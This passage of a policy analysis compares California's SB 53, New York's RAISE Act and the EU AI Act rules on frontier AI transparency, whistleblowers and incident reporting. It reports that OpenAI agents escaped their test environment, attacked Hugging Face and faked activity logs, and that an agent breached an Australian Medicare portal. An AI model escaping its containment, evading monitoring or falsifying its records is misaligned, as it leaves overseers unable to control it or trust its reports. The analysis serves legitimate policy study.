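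The Code also relaxes some requirements, including the access outside evaluators must get after release, if a model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and the company sees no new way for it to cause harm. This spares developers from repeating expensive work on weaker models. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and never went through its full process, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

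### The dispute over outside evaluation

New York dropped compulsory outside checks before California did. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have required developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance and to submit annual reports to the Attorney General. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025, after it raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Within days, California's working group published its final report, which called independent risk assessment essential to aligning companies' incentives with the public interest.

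The annual audits in Senator Wiener's July draft of SB 53 followed that advice. The auditor would have listed any substantial failures to follow the protocol and sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. Legislators removed the audits in September. The committee's staff listed them first among the cuts that addressed opponents' concerns, but did not record what the objection was. Another cut on the list removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. As the staff pointed out, this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected by SB 53 if they report a danger.

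Governor Hochul's rewrite then removed the most likely route for an audit requirement to return in New York. Her replacement text was nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and SB 53 no longer required audits by then. Both final laws require a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, but neither requires outside assessment. Illinois has also followed California's model, but it requires audits.

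The audits would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol. The states lost that means of verification, but the audits would not have created a minimum standard, because a company that followed a lenient protocol would still have received a clean report. An outside evaluator, by contrast, tests the model itself and may find a danger that the company's own test missed.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that developers could take. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and at least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The experts were judging what would work if developers did it, so their answers don't show that a legal mandate would produce good audits. The worry about effectiveness is fair, because auditors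 paid by developers have a reason to be lenient and there are few agreed standards to audit against. But it seems a better argument for giving the profession time to develop before a deadline, as the 2030 start date would have done, than for having no deadline. Singer and colleagues still list a stronger evaluation and assessment system among the things California needs.

The European Commission's Code gives outside evaluators a role before and after a model's release. It provides for independent evaluators to take part in testing before the release decision, with exceptions, and the company must tell the AI Office whether and how their input affected that decision. After release, the company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's written intermediate reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.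 That last version matters because a filter can hide an ability that a determined attacker would recover. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it generally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. However, the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it must publish.

### One model, two pass marks

Two hypothetical large frontier developers, Alder and Birch, have models with identical abilities. Each runs the same study, in which 40 volunteers with no laboratory training answer questions about producing a dangerous pathogen. Half may use only the internet, while the other half may also use the model with its safeguards off. In both studies, the internet-only group gets 20% of the answers right and the group with the model gets 35%, so the model adds 15 percentage points. Alder's framework treats any gain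 above 10 points as unacceptable, while Birch's sets the limit at 30.

In California, Birch can release its model at once. Alder must first do whatever its framework prescribes above the limit, perhaps six weeks of work on safeguards and a second study. If Alder releases the model without doing that work, it breaks the law, even though Birch can lawfully do the same. Alder's easiest legal alternative is to raise its own limit to 30 points and publish a justification. SB 53 does not oblige Birch to lower its limit, although customers and journalists may ask about it if they compare the two companies' published documents.

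New York permits the same two releases on the same terms. Birch would have to describe its threshold in detail, so outsiders would be more likely to discover that it is three times as lenient as Alder's.

Now suppose both companies have signed the EU Code. Alder must again add safeguards and reassess. Birch's decision depends on its safety margin. With 20 people in each group, and scores that typically vary by about 20 points from person to person, the statistical uncertainty is roughly 12 points either way, so the true effect could be as high as 27. If Birch adds 5 points for tricks that users may discover after release, the total is 32, which is over its limit, and it can't yet release the model. If it adds only 2, the total is 29 and it can go ahead.

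The Code doesn't say which addition is right, and it contains no number that rules out Birch's 30-point limit as too lenient. But Birch must justify both choices in its report to the AI Office, which will also have Alder's report and can ask why two companies with the same results disagree. A lenient pass mark is therefore harder to defend in the EU than in either state.

### Whether any of the texts fixes a minimum

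Senator Gounardes' office announced that the RAISE Act "sets a new floor for AI safety" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). This is true of paperwork, because a large developer with no safety framework must now write one and follow it. Neither New York nor California sets how much danger is acceptable or how thoroughly a developer must look for it, so both laws fail to meet the third condition of a uniform floor, a minimum level.

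New York's one possible way to add a minimum without new legislation is through its oversight office, which may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". However, the additional requirements that the act specifically mentions concern reporting and publication. A rule requiring developers to run a particular biological test would invite a lawsuit over whether the office had exceeded its powers, and a rule setting a passing score would be even harder to defend.

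The EU comes closer to a common floor for testing. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, whether or not the provider signs the Code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. This minimum changes as methods improve, which makes it harder to know in advance what will pass, but a fixed list of tests from 2025 would already be badly out of date. The definition of "state of the art" includes the forefront of research as well as company practice, so developers couldn't lower the standard simply by all testing less.

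The most concrete minimum in the three texts concerns theft of model weights. Under the Code, the threats a developer must protect against include outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The requirement doesn't apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The Code contains no comparable figure for how much help a model may give to someone who wants to build a weapon.

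## What must be disclosed, and to whom

California and New York let each developer choose its own tests, so a weak test does little harm to the company that uses it unless somebody notices. The public, the regulator and the company's own staff might notice, and the laws give each of them different information.

### The public

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the requirements. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any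 other steps it took to fulfill its framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list and deadline.

Neither law specifies how much detail a summary must contain. To judge a biological risk test, an outside researcher would need to know how many people took part, what they had to do and whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. A developer could leave all of that out and still have summarized the assessment. Each developer's framework also sets how much a model can change before the developer has to publish a new report, so a company that improves its model through many small updates might go a long time without publishing one.

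Developers may redact what they judge necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to anyone. The redaction rule may not matter much for transparency reports, because a company required to give only a summary can leave out a sensitive detail without explaining the omission.

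Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. It isn't limited to official documents, so it should also cover blog posts and interviews. This helps companies that pay outside experts to test their models, because a competitor can't lawfully get the same reputation for less money by falsely claiming to have done so.

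The ban doesn't apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Legislature's analysis lists this exception among the bill's late amendments. A company that honestly and reasonably relied on a flawed test therefore doesn't violate the ban. A company that discloses only the required minimum doesn't violate it either, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the published summaries short.

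California already had broader laws against deception. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it contained and monitored the models it was testing. Its heading cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to companies in any industry.

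The public learns less about risk from the EU's rules. Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, but this mostly helps copyright holders and doesn't cover what the model can do. Signatories of the Code of Practice also publish summaries of their framework and of their risk report on each model, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an accepted reference model.

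A decent argument for this approach is that a detailed account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would be useful to attackers, while a regulator can read it without that danger. But customers and rivals can't compare documents they never see, so the EU depends more than the states do on its regulator to catch a developer that does less than the others.

### The regulator

Large developers in California must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. Internal use matters because a company's most capable model is often unreleased, and the company may already be using it to write code. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but late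 amendments replaced this with confidential summaries that are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York adopted the same duty with two changes. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the oversight office's agreement. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can seek penalties. SB 53 expressly lets California's officials share incident reports and employees' reports with other government bodies, but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

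The word "any" weakens both laws, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. But its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, so a long silence would look suspicious. It is also doubtful whether "internal use" includes a model that is still in training or under test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state had subpoenaed the company, and complains that it received little more than public material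 and redacted messages.

New York will also require large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must list only those who own at least 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes.

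Registered developers also pay for the oversight office in "pro rata shares", a phrase the act doesn't define. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million, or at most 0.2% of its revenue. The charge is too small to affect competition among companies of this size, but it gives the regulator a budget that grows with its costs.

The statement contains no safety information. Its main value to outsiders is probably the public list of registered developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, found that as of January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above the compute threshold, and only OpenAI was also publicly known to exceed the revenue threshold.

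The EU's regulator gets much more information, and gets it earlier, because a provider's notice that a model will cross the compute threshold can arrive months before release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a "technical compliance dialogue" usually follows, in which the AI Office and the provider discuss how to improve the provider's risk assessments and safeguards. The AI Office began these talks in 2025 and still prefers them as a first step, although since August 2026 it can also demand information and access to the model.

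Every provider must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods and data, the computing power and energy used to build it, and, for models with systemic risk, the evaluation methods and results. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents about its abilities and limits.

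Under the Code, a signatory must also send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgment would no longer hold. It describes the tests and safeguards, attaches or links to outside evaluators' reports, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A specialist at the AI Office can use those examples to start to judge whether a test was any good, which is usually impossible from the summaries California requires.

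### The company's staff

Employees can see what a company leaves out of its documents. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

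If a company dismisses a safety engineer who made such a report and the engineer sues, the engineer must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for independent reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

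The bill also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers until early September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and expected some people to abuse a broader one. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough to qualify. That is a fair criticism of the high threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

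SB 53, however, protects a covered employee who reports a danger, or any violation of the act, before anyone is hurt. The newspaper's comparison with other industries therefore goes too far in concluding that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred. LawAI points out that California's general labor law also protects every employee who reports a violation of law to the government. A salesperson who learned that the company had lied in its transparency report would therefore be protected if they reported it to the Attorney General, but would have much weaker protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

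SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, who include many outside testers, and this seems the more serious flaw. The penalties are also low. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, but LawAI expects that an employee who sued for retaliation could still recover damages.

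The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. A contractor who tests models may therefore be better protected in New York than in California. New York lacks California's anonymous channel and quarterly reports to directors.

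A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that whom an employee tells can matter a great deal. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

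No public account shows that any of the three researchers relied on SB 53, though a report to the Attorney General could be confidential. All three may well count as covered employees. But METR is a private nonprofit and not one of the recipients SB 53 names, so conversations with it would probably not be protected on their own. The researchers would have a stronger case if they had raised the same concerns with a manager and the concerns involved a violation of the act or a catastrophic risk.

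### The three regimes compared

| Matter | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents at release | Transparency report; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Training content summary; under the Code, summary of the model report where necessary |
| False or misleading statements | Ban on statements about catastrophic risk and its management | Same | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests |
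| Notice to the regulator | None | Disclosure statement, with owners; share of the office's costs | Notice of a model in development |
| Risk documents for the regulator | Summaries of internal-use assessments, every three months by default | Same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, a model report |
| Staff | Special protection for safety employees; general labor law for others | General labor law only | EU whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors and relatives |

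### One release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, serves as the transparency report that California requires. It runs to more than 70 pages and includes far more than the statute requires, with sections on training data, internal deployment, attempts to get around the safeguards, and outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

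InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misbehavior. After reading the card, a competitor with a similar model would know to look for both problems, and customers would know to ask about them.

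Outsiders could also compare the card with OpenAI's promises. In May 2026 OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, committing to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the Astra card or the cards for two earlier releases. OpenAI had instead rated Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

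The card alone can't settle the disagreement. OpenAI may not have assigned the tiers, which would apparently break its own framework. It may have assigned them but left them out of the transparency report, in which case the report looks incomplete. Or it may believe that its older ratings satisfy the newer promise. Cal OES might know more from the confidential summaries, but those cover internal use, not the public release.

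New York's law would have added little. For a release after 1 January 2027, OpenAI could publish the same card, and readers would find the company's owners and contact details in the state's new documents.

If OpenAI put Astra on the EU market, the AI Office should have received a notice during development and, because OpenAI has signed the Code, a model report around the time of release. The four categories in OpenAI's framework match the four risks for which the Code requires tiers, so the missing ratings may well be in that report, where the AI Office could check them. But a rival deciding whether to test its own model for loss of control for another three weeks would still not know whether OpenAI had done the same.

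## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Developers can plan for a transparency report, which is due at release, but an incident report is due after something has gone wrong. Filing one also gives regulators a reason to scrutinize the company more closely. If every developer must report the same events, they all face that scrutiny, but if the law leaves out most real accidents, only the companies that report them voluntarily do.

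The most revealing test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack and its dates

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one) could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant them to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, while agents built on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied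 some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The attack caused no physical injuries.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages |
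| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to agents moving through the network; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, without grasping what the agents are doing |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has breached its systems |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the evaluations |
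| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General, who sued the company over the attack in November, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has published an account in which its own alert led it to the connection and it then notified Hugging Face. The order matters because the reporting deadlines depend on what a developer knew and when.

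### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is a "loss of control" of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers "bodily injury" as a result.
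4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York uses the same definition, and so does Illinois.

Under the California and New York laws, only deception by a model can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model are reportable only if they cause physical injury, though a single broken arm is enough. If a gang copied the weights of the world's most capable model and offered them for sale, the developer would not have to tell either state unless someone was injured as a result.

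Harm from a catastrophic risk need not be physical, but on the usual reading it must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agent that stole $900 million from a bank would not meet this threshold. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen code could count toward the damage total. A fall in a company's share price would not count, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis.

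The narrow definition also weakens the emergency rule. In both states, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if it learns that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. But this duty applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves took a model's weights and threatened to use them in an attack the next day. Because no one would yet have been hurt, the law would not clearly require the developer to call the police, though a sensible company would do so anyway.

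### The EU's serious incidents

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no billion-dollar minimum for property harm, and a breach of fundamental rights can count without any physical harm.

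Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report these incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, depending on the harm.

| Regime | Event | Deadline for first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
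| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Both states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering the risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
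| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

A signatory gets twice as long to report a death as a hacked server, probably because an early warning helps most while damage can still spread from one system to the next. A signatory must report if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof.

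The contents of the reports differ as much as the deadlines. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the Code, the first report must cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must send updates on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it.

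### Whether California required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His statement is the closest thing to an official ruling, although a court could disagree. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes more cautiously that the law arguably did not require a report, because it was unclear whether the attack met every part of the definition.

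The attack does not qualify under any of the categories that depend on harm, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining category is deception, where three points are open to argument.

To meet this condition, the agents must have deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking a log is much closer to deceiving the developer than escaping a test environment is. Snow made his statement two weeks before that finding, so it doesn't settle how Cal OES would judge the fuller evidence.

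Lawyers and journalists also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. Their reading seems better because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. If the exception covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened before release.

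The hardest question is whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt it, because an incident with little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. But the statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and the agents did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

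A prosecutor would therefore have a reasonable case, but a company lawyer could in good conscience have advised OpenAI not to file a report. This is a problem for a common floor because two developers could have the same accident, take reasonable legal advice and reach opposite conclusions about whether to tell the state.

### When OpenAI discovered the incident

If California did require a report, it was due at Cal OES within 15 days of discovery, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovery." It could mean when an engineer sees the evidence or only when someone senior understands it. At OpenAI those moments were weeks apart. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

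New York's law was not in force in July 2026. If it had been, the deadline would have been much shorter, at 72 hours, and the report would have gone to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the 72 hours can run from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't gain time by delaying the meeting to classify the event. The same dispute over the definition would have arisen, because a company could still argue that it had no reasonable belief in a *critical safety incident*, which depends on contested judgments about deception and catastrophic risk.

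The table gives the deadlines for three possible starting dates, on the assumption that each law covered the event.

| Starting point | California | New York (hypothetical) | EU Code, cybersecurity breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| Alert of 19 July | 3 August | 22 July | 24 July |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before every deadline counted from 19 or 20 July, and after every deadline counted from 27 June. The statement was a blog post, not a filing with a regulator, but a filing made that day would have been on time or late depending on which date the deadline is counted from.

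The reporting period for the attack on Hugging Face more naturally starts on the 19th or 20th, because the agents hadn't attacked it in June. The June alert matters only if the agents' movements inside OpenAI's network were already a reportable incident. By then, staff had traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board. A court would have to decide whether staff also knew enough to infer deception and greater catastrophic risk.

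None of these dates brings in the 24-hour rule, since nothing in the public accounts suggests an imminent danger to anyone's life.

### Whether the EU required a report

The EU rules fit what happened more closely, because the Code's five-day deadline specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and OpenAI has signed the Code. A signatory could object that a voluntary code can't widen the Act, so a breach counts only if it also leads to one of the four results in Article 3. Serious harm to property would then be the result most likely to apply, and its deadline is 15 days. Root-level control of a company's server and the theft of its code might well qualify, though the Act doesn't define "serious".

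The larger doubt is whether the rules cover the model that did most of the damage. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover this one, which was unreleased. OpenAI might still have had to report the smaller part of the attack, which GPT-5.6 Sol's agents carried out, if that model was on the EU market. The rules could also cover the research model if OpenAI developed it from one it had already released, because the Commission could then treat the two as stages in a single model's lifecycle. OpenAI says only that the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether it was developed that way.

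If the duty did apply, the AI Office should have received a first report by 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI made the connection. The duty already existed then, although the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

### The Medicare portal

In a second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

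With only minor effects, the breach does not meet California's tests for harm and would not meet New York's. It could still be reportable if the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk, but a break-in alone isn't evidence of that. In the EU, it would be reportable if it was a serious cybersecurity breach and the AI Act covered the model. It is arguable whether harm to a government outside the EU is enough, since Article 3 does not expressly limit where an incident must occur, but its protection of fundamental rights refers to EU law.

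California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a delay of about three months doesn't by itself prove that a report was late. A developer that discovered such a breach on 30 June would have until 15 July to report it, but one that first found the breach in its logs on 1 September would have until 16 September.

In any case, the report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules on general-purpose models require a developer to notify the victim of an incident, though data protection and other laws may. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports only with American bodies. The EU has a better route for sharing information abroad, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

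According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI had itself notified 100 outside organizations by 30 September. The notices covered cases in which its models had bypassed security controls, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. This category is far wider than either state's definition.

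### What regulators have received

California has not published how many incident reports it has received. Developers file them through a confidential portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public can also use the portal, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review others.

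Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that aggregates the incidents it has reviewed and omits the companies' names. New York's first summary is due in January 2028. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because there are so few frontier developers. If the first summary covered a single cyberattack, most readers would guess which developer was involved, so Cal OES may have to leave out the details that would make the summary useful.

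Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of incident reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies aren't reporting, and outsiders can't tell which.

Other evidence suggests that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong. The Attorney General's investigation revealed OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A reporting duty that covered those events would have required OpenAI to provide at least a date and a short description of each without a subpoena.

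A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because an office notified of every stolen password would have trouble finding the serious cases. But an incident can be much more serious than a stolen password and still cause fewer than 50 casualties.

Reporting an incident to law enforcement does not satisfy a duty to report it to Cal OES. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, according to The National (2026), but the FBI declined to say whether OpenAI had contacted it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

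### Proposals to add near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. New York's legislature came close to covering such events in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request when the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would have met that requirement much more easily, although developers could still have disputed the increase in risk. Senator Wiener believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack too.

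Arnold and Llerena want the states to return to something like this. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm resulted, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They think the states have the order backwards, because the first report depends on findings that often require an investigation, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether catastrophic risk has increased.

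They accept that a broader duty would need lighter paperwork. A developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and explain later, and could group less urgent events into periodic reports. They also want regulators to have the power to ask follow-up questions, such as how long the company took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar events before. For the Hugging Face attack, the answers to those two questions were the most important, and California's form includes neither.

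OpenAI wants California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This request addresses a different weakness, which is that both states' deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that spends little on monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents than one that watches its agents closely. Adding near misses to the list without requiring developers to look for them would increase the advantage of companies that monitor less.

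New York may be able to act first, because its oversight office can adopt "additional reporting or publication requirements". A rule on near misses would fit that power better than a rule on testing. But the example in the act is information about what follows a critical safety incident, so a developer could argue that the office can ask for more detail on reportable incidents but can't add new kinds of incident. In California, Cal OES can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but changing the definition of an incident would take a new statute. Ziosi and colleagues list better information on serious incidents among the improvements California needs.

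The EU already collects some of this information. The Code requires a signatory's final report on a serious incident to include related patterns, such as data on near misses. Signatories do not have to report a near miss that isn't followed by a serious incident.

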